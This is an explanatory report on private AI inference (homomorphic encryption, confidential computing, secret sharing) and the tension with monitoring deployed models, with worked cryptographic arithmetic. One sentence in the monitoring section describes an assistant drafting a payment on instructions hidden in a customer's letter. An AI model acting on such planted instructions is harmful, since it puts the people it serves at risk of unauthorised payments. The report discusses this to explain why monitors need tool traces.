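# Encrypted Inference and Model Monitoring in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

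## What an AI service handles, and what protecting and monitoring it mean

Inference means running a trained machine-learning model on a new input. Private inference means doing this on someone else's computers without letting whoever controls them read the input or the output. Some methods are mathematical, chiefly homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data that stays encrypted. Others rely on hardware, chiefly trusted execution environments, which are areas of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Model monitoring means checking a deployed model for falling accuracy, misuse and bad behaviour. Most monitors work by reading inputs and outputs, so a company that adopts private inference can lose the ability to see what its own model is doing.

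The client sends a request, the provider serves the model, and the cloud operator owns the machines. The provider and the cloud operator are often the same company, but not always. For example, Apple serves some of its newer AI features from Google's data centres, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026).

Requests to AI services can differ widely, as two hypothetical examples show. A hospital sends a row of about forty numbers per patient (age, laboratory values, earlier admissions) to a risk classifier that an outside vendor runs in a public cloud. The classifier returns one number, the probability that the patient will need readmission within thirty days. A bank gives its staff an assistant built on a hosted language model. A clerk types a question, software adds passages from the customer's file, and the model writes an answer. The model can also call tools, including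 one that drafts payments.

### The path of a request

Suppose the clerk asks whether a customer qualifies for a larger overdraft. On an ordinary service, without any private inference, the question passes through these stages:

| Stage | What is there | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's computer | The question and the earlier conversation | Plaintext |
| Public network | The same, inside an encrypted connection | Ciphertext |
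| Provider's front end or load balancer | The whole request | Plaintext |
| Links between internal services | The whole request | Ciphertext, if the provider encrypts internal traffic |
| Gateway, middleware, retriever | The request plus passages from the customer's file | Plaintext |
| Tokenizer | The text as a list of numbers | Plaintext |
| Model on its processors | Intermediate values and model weights | Plaintext |
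| Cache | Intermediate values kept for reuse | Plaintext in memory, sometimes ciphertext in storage |
| Logs | Prompt, response, results of safety checks | Plaintext to any person or program with access |

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, protects a request as it crosses the public network, up to the first machine that accepts incoming traffic. At Google, that machine is part of a system called Google Front End, which ends the TLS connection, counters denial-of-service attacks and distributes requests among the servers behind it (Google Cloud, 2025). Google then encrypts the request again for each hop between internal services. The text is therefore encrypted in transit but readable by each service that handles it. A provider may also use another company's service to decrypt requests. OpenAI, for example, uses a service from Cloudflare, a network company,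 for its American and European regional addresses.

*Model-Side Confidential Inference Leveraging OpenSSL for End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference Pipelines* (Aziz and Shende, 2025) lists the places where prompts are exposed even when TLS and disk encryption are both on: gateways, reverse proxies, logs and monitoring systems, agent middleware, retrievers and the inference software itself. The retriever is the bank's main concern because it may add a year of account history to the one sentence the clerk typed.

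The tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Anyone who has the vocabulary can reverse this, so the numbers are as readable as plaintext. The model turns each number into a vector and passes the vectors through many layers that multiply them by its weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that data under ordinary encryption must be decrypted for this step because the matrix multiplications require the actual values of inputs and weights and produce the actual values of outputs. Large models also spread this work over several processors. Google Cloud's account of its encrypted internal networks explicitly excludes the very fast links between those processors, so it doesn't cover the intermediate values that cross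 them.

While generating an answer, the model caches a key vector and a value vector for each token in each attention layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Providers also keep these caches to reuse across requests that begin with the same text. OpenAI may hold encrypted key and value data for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, and the server has to decrypt it before reuse. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs longer, by default for up to 30 days, or beyond that where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of OpenAI's classifiers.

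The hospital's request goes through fewer steps because it has no text to tokenize and no conversation to cache. Its forty numbers still reach the front end, the classifier and the log in plaintext.

### Three states of data, and where TLS stops

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (crossing a network) and data in use (in memory while a processor works on it). Disk encryption routinely protects data at rest, and TLS routinely protects data in transit. Data in use is harder to protect, and every method of private inference is designed to protect it.

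End-to-end encryption in messaging promises much more than TLS, though people sometimes confuse the two because TLS runs unbroken from the client to a server. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines the guarantee to mean that nobody except the sender and the intended recipients can learn anything about the content. The platform that passes messages between them would break this guarantee if it could tell even which letter a message begins with, or whether it contains a given word. The formal definition lets an eavesdropper know the message's length, but requires that no feasible computation can guess any function of the content noticeably better than chance.

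An AI provider answers messages rather than just relaying them. TLS treats the provider as the recipient and gives it the readable text, which end-to-end encryption would withhold from a messaging platform. Applying the end-to-end standard to an AI service would mean treating the model as the recipient and the company running it as an outsider. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) adopts a standard of this kind, under which only the client can read the prompt and the completion.

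Few AI services have tried to prevent the provider from reading users' requests. *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced Apple's attempt in 2024, says that complete end-to-end encryption was not an option because a large model needs unencrypted access to the request. Apple's devices instead encrypt requests for particular machines that have been checked, and the load balancers in between have no key to decrypt them. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a similar arrangement, in which the client encrypts directly to a protected environment. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), a cloud chatbot's provider can normally read the conversation, and Meta announced its Incognito Chat as a departure from this.

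Knodel and colleagues extend the strict definition to anything derived from the content, so sending the provider even a single bit to flag a message as dangerous would count as a breach. They accept AI processing outside the user's device only if no third party can see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and if the system uses the content solely to fulfil that user's requests. A provider that wants even a minimal alert must therefore make a weaker promise than messaging apps do, and should say so.

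### What needs protection, and from whom

An AI service handles prompts, responses, intermediate values, model weights and metadata. Hosted models receive prompts verbatim, and *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) cites earlier research in which such inputs ended up in persistent logs or a model's memory, or leaked through other parts of the system. Intermediate values also need protection because they carry traces of both the prompt and the weights. The weights are the provider's property and often its main asset. Metadata, which is easy to overlook, includes who sent a request, when, from which address, how much text was involved and which model was used. OpenAI's regional storage option covers customer content but not account data and usage statistics, which the company may store elsewhere. Apple protects metadata with single-use credentials that do not identify the user and an outside relay that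 hides the device's network address.

A network observer is the weakest of the adversaries, because TLS leaves only addresses, timing and sizes visible. The cloud operator controls the machines. The provider's staff may have both a duty to read users' data and the technical means to do so. Microsoft, for example, states that its systems and personnel analyse prompts and completions for harmful content and patterns of misuse. Apple is concerned about emergencies, when an engineer fixing an outage may accidentally copy live data or set a load balancer to log thousands of requests. A criminal who steals that engineer's credentials gets the same access.

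Other customers share the provider's machines and software. Even when the model runs on the user's own computer, other programs can share the machine or the model server. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) considers both a second client of a local model server and an ordinary program, such as a browser extension, that runs under the same user account and searches memory for leftover prompts.

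The client can also be the attacker. *SpliTEE* (2026) sets out the competing goals of hiding the weights from the user and the prompt from the provider. Keeping the model on a remote server largely protects the weights, unless a privacy scheme sends intermediate values back to the client. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) reports an attack on such a scheme that recovered close approximations of small models' weights with about a dollar's worth of queries. A provider that rents its servers also has to worry about the cloud operator's administrators getting the weights, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) notes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore have each of the three parties treat the other two as threats.

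Cryptographers also classify adversaries by whether they follow the agreed procedure. A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) adversary follows it but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A malicious adversary may do anything, including sending malformed data, running a different model, or altering the answer. According to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026), most systems for private inference on transformers (the design behind today's language models) assume a semi-honest adversary because protecting against malicious ones adds substantial cryptographic overhead.

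*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) defends the assumption that a cloud provider will not tamper on economic grounds, since the provider depends on its customers' trust and would lose it if tampering were detected. This argument seems reasonable for company policy, but it is much less persuasive for a rogue administrator or an intruder, who has no reputation to protect. It also gives little reason to rule out tampering that nobody can detect.

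*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a system for running the language model Llama 3 8B, in which the client tokenizes the prompt, looks up the vectors, encrypts them and keeps the secret key, while the server computes on ciphertext throughout. Its threat model assumes a semi-honest server and excludes malicious servers and side channels (information that escapes through timing, memory access and similar routes). It also treats the length of the input as public and does not protect the model's weights, which does not matter for Llama 3 because anyone can download them. A bank could use such a system to hide its prompts from a curious engineer with access to the server. A provider with a secret model could not adopt it unchanged, because the client needs the model's table of vectors to prepare the input.

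### Four promises

Confidentiality means a named party cannot read the data. Integrity means the stated model ran, unaltered, on the input the client sent. No retention means the provider keeps no copy of the data after answering. No training means the provider does not use the data to improve its models. Sales material often doesn't distinguish these guarantees, and a customer who is promised one may assume the others.

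Since March 2023, OpenAI has by default not trained on data sent through its API, but it still keeps that data in 30-day logs. Approved customers can obtain zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs, but the servers still process it in plaintext. Even then, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in it. Consumer chatbots have separate permissions for more uses of data. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares five chatbots on how they use data for training, human annotation and advertising, and how they share it with vendors and connected services.

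If data is confidential from the provider, promises about retention and training are largely redundant, because the provider has nothing readable to keep or learn from. Those promises alone, however, do not prevent the provider from reading the data. Integrity is separate from these protections. A server could compute the hospital's encrypted answers with a cheaper, worse classifier without ever seeing a patient's data. It could also prove which classifier it ran and then publish the records.

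The promises also differ in how an outsider might check them. Apple points out that researchers generally cannot verify an ordinary cloud service's claim that it does not log certain data, and that a routine software update can start the logging by mistake.

### What monitoring needs to see

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in operation. Its six categories of monitoring range from infrastructure to effects on society. Keeping servers fast and available requires only telemetry, such as response times and error counts. Privacy problems start when monitoring has to check whether the outputs are still correct and whether the system's use and behaviour are acceptable.

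A model can stay online and return well-formed answers while their quality falls, without any software error. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call this silent failure in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. To detect it in the hospital's classifier, a monitor needs the input rows, the predictions and the true outcomes, which take thirty days to arrive. Until then, it can check for drift by comparing recent inputs and predictions with a reference sample. But Naveed and colleagues caution that a shift in predictions does not establish that performance has dropped. In a bad influenza season, for example, the classifier may correctly predict that more patients are at risk.

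The bank assistant's responses can seldom be compared with a single correct answer, so monitoring their quality requires the full prompt and response, along with a judgement from a person or another model. If the assistant looks things up, monitoring also requires the retrieved passages, to distinguish a bad search from a bad answer.

Checking for unacceptable use or behaviour also requires prompts and responses, and often a record of who sent them over time, because a clerk who looks up a neighbour's account may ask questions that are each harmless on their own. If the model uses tools, monitoring also requires a trace of its steps, because the model can take an unsafe action, such as drafting a payment on instructions hidden in a customer's letter, and still give a satisfactory final answer.

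The hospital already holds its inputs, predictions and outcomes in plaintext and wants the classifier to be accurate, so it could measure accuracy itself and tell the vendor only the totals. A provider can't rely on the client to check for misuse in the same way, because the client may be the one misusing the service. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner", and Rao and colleagues list the risk that monitoring infringes privacy among the barriers still to overcome. By August 2026 the largest providers had taken different approaches, as shown by the headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

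## Homomorphic encryption: computing on data that stays encrypted

With homomorphic encryption, only the client holds the secret key, and the server adds and multiplies numbers it cannot read. The client doesn't have to trust the server's hardware or software, and it can go offline while the server works. The drawback is that the computation is slow. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that encrypted language-model inference takes roughly ten thousand times as long as ordinary inference.

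Most of this work uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. Its results always contain small errors, which neural networks usually tolerate.

### Encrypting, adding and multiplying

CKKS covers each number with a large random mask that only the key holder can remove, and adds a small random error. Without the error, anyone who knew what a few ciphertexts contained could find the key by solving linear equations. The error turns this into the Learning With Errors (LWE) problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly. CKKS relies on a variant called Ring-LWE, which replaces single numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients.

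The arithmetic is easier to follow with single whole numbers. Suppose the secret key s is 3, though a real key must be much harder to guess. Every result is a remainder after division by 1,000,000 (the modulus), and a scale of 100 turns 3.2 into 320 and 1.5 into 150. To encrypt 3.2, the client adds an error of 1 to get 321, picks a random number a, and chooses b so that b + 3a leaves the remainder 321. It encrypts 1.5 the same way with an error of −2, and sends the server only a and b for each number.

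| Number | a | b | Remainder of b + 3a | Decrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 456,789 | 629,954 | 321 | 3.21 |
| 1.5 | 203,050 | 390,998 | 148 | 1.48 |
| Their sum | 659,839 | 20,952 | 469 | 4.69 |

The server gets the last row by adding the two values of a and the two values of b. The exact sum is 4.7.

To multiply, the server expands (b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s), treating s as an unknown. The resulting ciphertext has three parts, the coefficients of 1, s and s², and decrypts to 321 × 148 = 47,508. Both inputs were scaled by 100, so the client divides by 10,000 and gets 4.7508, whereas the exact product is 4.8. The client also supplies evaluation keys, one of which lets the server reduce the three parts to two. This step, called key switching, takes a lot of computation.

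The server then rescales by dividing both the ciphertext and the modulus by 100, which leaves a value of about 475 and a modulus of 10,000. Squaring that value would give about 225,625, which is more than the modulus, so the result would wrap around and be wrong. The original ciphertext allowed one multiplication, or one level, and the server has now used it.

Real ciphertexts have many more levels. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and builds the modulus from 64 primes of 28 bits each. Each rescaling drops one or more primes. Adding primes gives more levels, but for polynomials of a given length, a larger modulus weakens the encryption.

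### Packing and rotation

A CKKS ciphertext holds a vector of numbers in positions called slots. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients provides 32,768 slots, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. The server can rotate the vector, shifting every value by the same number of places and wrapping those at the end around to the start, but it can't pick out a single slot.

Rotation allows numbers inside one ciphertext to be added together. For example, multiplying the encrypted vector (1, 2, 3, 4) by the weights (2, 1, 0, 3) slot by slot gives (2, 2, 0, 12). Adding a copy rotated by two places gives (2, 14, 2, 14), and adding a copy of that rotated by one place gives 16 in every slot, which is the weighted sum. Summing four numbers this way takes two rotations, and summing 64 takes six.

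Homomorphic encryption is quite practical if the vendor's classifier is a model as simple as logistic regression. The hospital's forty numbers per patient fit into 64 slots, so one ciphertext could hold 512 patients. The server needs one multiplication by the weights and six rotations, which together use a single level, and the hospital can apply the logistic function itself after decryption.

Additions and rotations use up no levels (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *FESC*). Rotations still take time because each one requires a key switch. The evaluation keys for a neural network typically occupy 10 to 50 gigabytes.

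### Polynomials, levels and bootstrapping

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so the server has to replace any other function with a polynomial. Each squaring takes one level, so computing x² takes one level and x⁴ takes two. A polynomial of degree d uses about log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up. Degree 15 needs four levels, degree 16 needs five, and degree 128 needs eight. The number of multiplications between ciphertexts grows faster, roughly with the square root of d.

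When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the server has to bootstrap it. The server first treats the ciphertext as if it had a much larger modulus. In the example above, the value 475 would then decrypt to 475 plus an unknown multiple of the old modulus, 10,000. To remove the multiple, the server evaluates a polynomial that approximates a sine wave, which repeats at regular intervals as remainders do. The data stays encrypted throughout, and the server never learns the value or the key.

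Bootstrapping uses up many of the levels it restores. In Jayashankar and colleagues' configuration, it uses 33 levels and returns the ciphertext to level 18. One bootstrap takes 14.5 milliseconds on a single Nvidia B200, a recent data-centre GPU. They count 997 bootstraps for one pass through BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, and 5,890 for Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

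### Running a transformer on ciphertexts

In THEMIS, the open-source Llama 3 8B system described earlier, the server keeps the model's weights in plaintext, so multiplying by a weight matrix combines plaintext with ciphertext. Attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with each other, requires more computation because it multiplies two encrypted matrices.

The server has to flatten each matrix into a vector before it can use the slots. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) gives an example in which the server takes the entries along the diagonals. A matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8) and (9, 10, 11, 12) becomes the vector (1, 6, 11, 4, 5, 10, 3, 8, 9, 2, 7, 12). The server can multiply two matrices in this form using rotations, slot-by-slot multiplications and additions, and the whole product uses only one level. The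 baby-step giant-step technique reduces the number of rotations for a matrix of width d from about d to a small multiple of the square root of d.

The layout strongly affects speed because the server needs more rotations to rearrange the output of one step if it doesn't suit the next. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) also identifies rigid packing and deep polynomials as the two conflicts between encryption and transformers. With the same model and hardware, THEMIS ran 4.5 times as fast as an earlier layout, largely because it avoided encoding the same weights repeatedly. The encoded weights of Llama-3-8B would also take up 112 terabytes of memory, which Jayashankar and colleagues compress to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns in the encoding.

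Some systems fill the slots with several inputs at once, so they need fewer rotations per input. This works for a hospital that submits a day's patient data together, but it is much less useful to a single bank clerk, because different customers would have to share a key.

#### Softmax, GELU and normalisation

Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The server can approximate eˣ as (1 + x/2ᵏ) raised to the power 2ᵏ, with k set to 7 or 8, which takes seven or eight squarings. For division, it can use Newton's method. To find 1/a, it starts from a guess g and repeatedly replaces g with g(2 − ag), using more levels each round. If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next two guesses are 0.24 and 0.2496.

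Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, use a shallower method, whose main calculation takes eight levels instead of the 13 in the design they started from. They divide the scores by four, approximate the exponential with a degree-15 polynomial, and then normalise and square the results twice.

GELU and the similar function SiLU are smooth curves that leave large positive values almost unchanged and push negative ones towards zero. The server replaces them with polynomials fitted to a fixed interval, such as −16 to 16. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, so the server must also approximate one over a square root.

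The width of the interval largely determines how much computation is needed. In the THEMIS paper's bound, the polynomial degree sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width. This is a serious difficulty for Llama, where a few internal values are very large. Park and colleagues found inputs to normalisation as large as 2,244. They reduced the maximum to 7.65 by putting a short fixed prefix before the user's text, which works because the extreme values arise when the model first processes certain special tokens. They also rotate the vectors (a different operation from rotating slots) to spread large values over many coordinates, and merge these rotations into the weights in advance.

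Small CKKS errors do little harm. Park and colleagues simulated them in plaintext and found that Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed at its ordinary value of 6.13 with 12 bits of precision and rose to 6.33 with nine bits.

An input outside the fitted interval is more worrying because a polynomial can grow very quickly there. The THEMIS paper compared two general collections of English text and found that their ranges were similar overall but differed in some layers. This similarity does not guarantee that future inputs will stay in range. Jayashankar and colleagues leave robustness to unusual and adversarial inputs for future work. The provider of an ordinary service could log such failures, but under homomorphic encryption the server can't see that one has happened.

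Some researchers replace the functions that are slow to compute under encryption with simpler ones, but they then have to retrain the model. A bank that wants a particular commercial model may not be able to retrain it.

#### Generating text

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then produces one token at a time. The server can keep the encrypted keys and values from earlier tokens in a cache, as an ordinary service does with unencrypted ones. For each new token, the server multiplies the encrypted query by the cached keys and uses the result to weight the cached values.

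Park and colleagues divide the cache into public and private parts. The server processes the public part of the prompt in plaintext and the private part under encryption, so much of the attention step combines ciphertexts with plaintexts. This reduces computation, but someone has to decide which part of the prompt is safe to leave unencrypted. The bank's assistant would still need to encrypt the customer's file, which is long and is the part that most needs protecting.

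The model's last layer produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and either the server or the client has to use those scores to choose the next token. *Hyperion* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples from 32,000 encrypted candidates in 0.14 seconds on a GPU. The server would then have to look up the vector for a token it can't read and add the token's keys and values to the cache. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi regard combining all of this in one system as an open problem. The client could instead decrypt the scores, choose the token and send back its encrypted vector, but it would then have to stay online until the answer is complete.

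### Results so far

In 2016, CryptoNets showed that a server could run a small neural network on encrypted data. According to *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), early systems of this kind either left the non-linear steps to the client or used simple polynomials that reduced accuracy.

Encrypted inference has since become much faster. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, an early CKKS version took half an hour per image, and a later one took about six minutes, most of it spent on bootstrapping. Li and colleagues reached 16.9 seconds by running the first layers unencrypted on the client. Jayashankar and colleagues encrypted the whole calculation and took 0.3 seconds on eight B200 GPUs, with the same 91.4% accuracy as the unencrypted model.

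For language models, the usual reference point is THOR, a 2025 system that took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by 52.8%, mainly by removing rotations, and reports 2.36 minutes per input when averaged over a batch. The tutorial by Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi gives a time of 100.55 seconds for Tricycle, a system developed mainly by Lim. The newest times come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose compiler automatically divides the work among GPUs.

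| Source | Model | Hardware | Encrypted tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | BERT-Base | 8 B200 | 128 | 8.8 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | 8 H100 | 128 | 4.94 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Last 128 of up to 4,096 | 85 s for the prompt, then 33 s per output token |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 | 366.4 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200 | 128 | 43 s |
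| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 128 | 21.6 s |

The three Llama-3-8B times cover only the prompt, not the generation of an answer. Park and colleagues estimate generation time by timing one of the model's 32 layers and multiplying by 32, but they leave out the choice of the next token. Their later slides report 15 seconds to the first token on eight RTX 5090s, compared with 134 seconds for the system of Jayashankar and colleagues, a figure since superseded by the 43 seconds in the table.

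At 33 seconds per token, a 100-token answer to the bank's clerk would take 55 minutes after the prompt. The 128 encrypted tokens would hold about a hundred English words, enough for the question but not for a year of account history.

The accuracy results are encouraging, though the evidence is more limited for large models. Encrypted BERT-Base scored 69.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as the unencrypted model. Jayashankar and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B only on multiple-choice questions, because 128 tokens are too few for the standard benchmarks.

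Al Badawi and colleagues count 20 CKKS systems that run a language model from start to finish, with up to eight billion parameters. Only a fifth of the implementations they surveyed run a standard model on a fully encrypted prompt without retraining the model or replacing parts of it. The rest change the model or leave some of the prompt unencrypted, so comparing reported running times can mislead. Zhu and colleagues list EncryptedLLM, THOR and MOAI among the systems that need no help from the client. Even within this group, the models and approximations differ.

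### Can the gap close?

Jayashankar and colleagues timed the same models without encryption, so the survey's factor of ten thousand can be checked. On one B200, Llama-3-8B takes 241 seconds with encryption and 0.02 seconds without, a ratio of about 12,000. The ratio is lower for smaller models, at about 5,700 for BERT-Base and 230 for ResNet-20.

Recent results give good reason to expect further improvement. You and colleagues ran THOR's BERT-Base program on one A100 in 24.6 seconds, down from 602, mostly through better software. They also processed a Llama-3-8B prompt on one H100 in 94.5 seconds, where Jayashankar and colleagues needed 370. The unencrypted model takes 0.03 seconds on that GPU, so the slowdown falls from a factor of about 12,000 to about 3,000. This comparison is rough, since the two systems use different approximations and the unencrypted time has only one significant digit,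 but it suggests that the survey's estimate from the first half of 2026 is already somewhat out of date.

An encrypted service can also be useful at less than plaintext speed. Five tokens a second would be comfortable for someone reading the answer as it appears. Reaching that rate from 33 seconds per token requires a speed-up of about 165 times.

Extra hardware alone won't deliver this. In tests by You and colleagues, Llama-3-8B runs only about four times as fast on eight GPUs as on one, because parts of the calculation must happen in order and the GPUs spend time exchanging data. Custom chips look less promising than they once did. Using eight B200 GPUs, Jayashankar and colleagues matched one proposed chip design and came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest they considered. The figures for those chips come from simulations. The chip designs also follow a fixed schedule that can't accommodate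 a model too large for their own memory.

The workload is also growing. Prompts with retrieved documents run to thousands of tokens, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the encrypted length. Commercial models have far more than eight billion parameters. Given the recent pace, another tenfold improvement on today's test cases seems likely. That would make short encrypted prompts to small models tolerable, but a long private conversation with a leading model would still be far from practical.

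The survey, written by employees of Duality Technologies, similarly concludes that CKKS inference is algorithmically feasible but still impractical for many applications in which a person is waiting. The company sells privacy technology, so it has little reason to play down the method. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest using CKKS inference where nobody is waiting, for example to screen bank transactions for money laundering, search documents in a lawsuit or assess a patient's genetic risk. The hospital's classifier belongs in this group and is small enough that the delay would hardly matter.

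### What the encryption does not guarantee

Homomorphic encryption provides confidentiality but not integrity. A dishonest server could swap in a worse classifier or add a constant to the hospital's encrypted risk scores, and the results would still decrypt normally. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude such a server from their threat model. Detecting the tampering requires a separate proof of the computation, which adds overhead.

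CKKS has a further weakness when the client shares what it decrypts, as Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio demonstrated in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021). A decrypted CKKS value still contains the small error that protects the key. In the example above, the server knows that a is 659,839 and b is 20,952. If the client tells it that the sum decrypted to exactly 469, the server can write 469 = 20,952 + 659,839s, up to a multiple of 1,000,000, and solve for the key, s. It can then read everything else encrypted with that key.

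This could easily happen by accident, for example if a vendor asks the hospital to send back the decrypted risk scores so it can check its classifier. The usual defence is to add fresh random noise to a decrypted value before sharing it, enough to hide the original error. The noise reduces precision somewhat, and the software has to add it every time a value is shared. A client that never reveals its decrypted results avoids the problem.

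### The lattice results of November 2026

The security of CKKS depends on Ring-LWE being hard to solve. Ring-LWE is a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) with extra algebraic structure that makes computation faster. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits this kind of structure. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size but much more slowly than an exponential.

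The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the work in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to CIRG, the algorithm attacks certain structured-lattice problems, including "some versions of Ring- and Module-LWE". Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, so the results provide no new way to read CKKS ciphertexts with today's computers.

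Much of the reassurance that followed concerned other systems. CIRG found that the new attack needs far more computation than earlier ones against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing data. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026) states in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company believes they pose no real-world risk to today's security.

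None of this gives a security estimate for CKKS. The amount of computation the attack needs depends on the exact version of the problem and on its size, and homomorphic encryption uses very long polynomials and a very large modulus. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future, but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the NIST standards "or other practical structured-lattice systems", which include CKKS. Estimating the security of CKKS would require knowing whether the attack covers its version of Ring-LWE and how much computation the attack would need at the parameters in use, such as 65,536 coefficients and a total modulus of almost 1,800 bits.

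The uncertainty matters most for data that must stay secret for decades, such as the hospital's records, because a server could store the ciphertexts until a large quantum computer exists. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. That works for exchanging keys, but a second layer of encryption around a CKKS ciphertext would protect it only on the network, since the server must remove that layer before computing. Moving to unstructured lattices, whose security the new results tend to support, would also be inefficient, because CKKS relies on the ring structure to pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

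A few days later, a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI caused some confusion by disclosing that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Those weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

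## Secure multi-party computation: splitting a prediction between machines

Secure multi-party computation lets two or more machines compute a result together without any of them seeing the others' inputs. For neural networks, most systems split each number into random-looking pieces called shares and do the arithmetic on the shares. This takes much less computation than homomorphic encryption, but the machines have to exchange messages throughout, and a single prediction can require gigabytes of traffic.

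### Adding and multiplying with shares

In additive secret sharing, the shares of a number add up to that number, modulo a fixed value. Suppose the modulus is 101 and the hospital wants to hide x = 7 from two machines, A and B. The hospital picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 60, and sends it to A. It sends 48 to B, because 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. A would be just as likely to receive 60 if x were any other number, so its share reveals nothing about x, however much computing power A has. The vendor splits a weight, w = 3, into 20 and 84 in the same way.

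To add x and w, each machine adds its own two shares. A gets 80 and B gets 132, which is 31 modulo 101. These results add up to 10 modulo 101. Neither machine has to send anything to do this, or to multiply a value by a number that both machines know.

Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, because (60 + 48)(20 + 84) contains terms such as 60 × 84, which need one share from each machine. A method that Donald Beaver published in 1991 solves this with two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all prepared in advance. Here a is 5, b is 9 and c is 45. Each machine has a share of each number but doesn't know the number itself.

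| Value | A's share | B's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| w | 20 | 84 | 3 |
| a | 33 | 73 | 5 |
| b | 90 | 20 | 9 |
| c | 71 | 75 | 45 |
| x − a | 27 | 76 | 2 |
| w − b | 31 | 64 | 95, or −6 |
| xw | 41 | 81 | 21 |

The machines send each other their shares of x − a and w − b, so both learn that these are 2 and −6. This is safe because the random a and b hide x and w. Since x is a + 2 and w is b − 6, the product is ab + 2b − 6a − 12, or 45 + 18 − 30 − 12 = 21. Each machine computes c + 2b − 6a with its own shares, and A alone subtracts the 12. A ends up with 41 and B with 81, which add up to 21 modulo 101.

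Each multiplication therefore requires a message in each direction and uses up a triple. If the machines reused a to hide a second number, the opened values would reveal the difference between that number and x. The machines can send the messages for independent multiplications together, so the number of rounds depends on how many multiplications have to happen one after another. The amount of data depends on the total number of multiplications.

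With 64-bit numbers, a common choice, one multiplication requires the machines to exchange 32 bytes. The hospital's risk score is a sum of forty products, so computing it takes 1,280 bytes and one round of communication. The protocol hides the calculation but not what the scores reveal, so the vendor should be careful about returning raw scores. The hospital could use about forty-one of them to solve for all the weights.

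### Comparisons and other non-linear steps

Shares are poorly suited to comparisons, because neither machine can determine alone even whether a number is negative. Modulo 101, the numbers from 51 to 100 can stand for −50 to −1. If A's share is 60, the shared number is 7 if B's share is 48, but −21 if B's share is 20.

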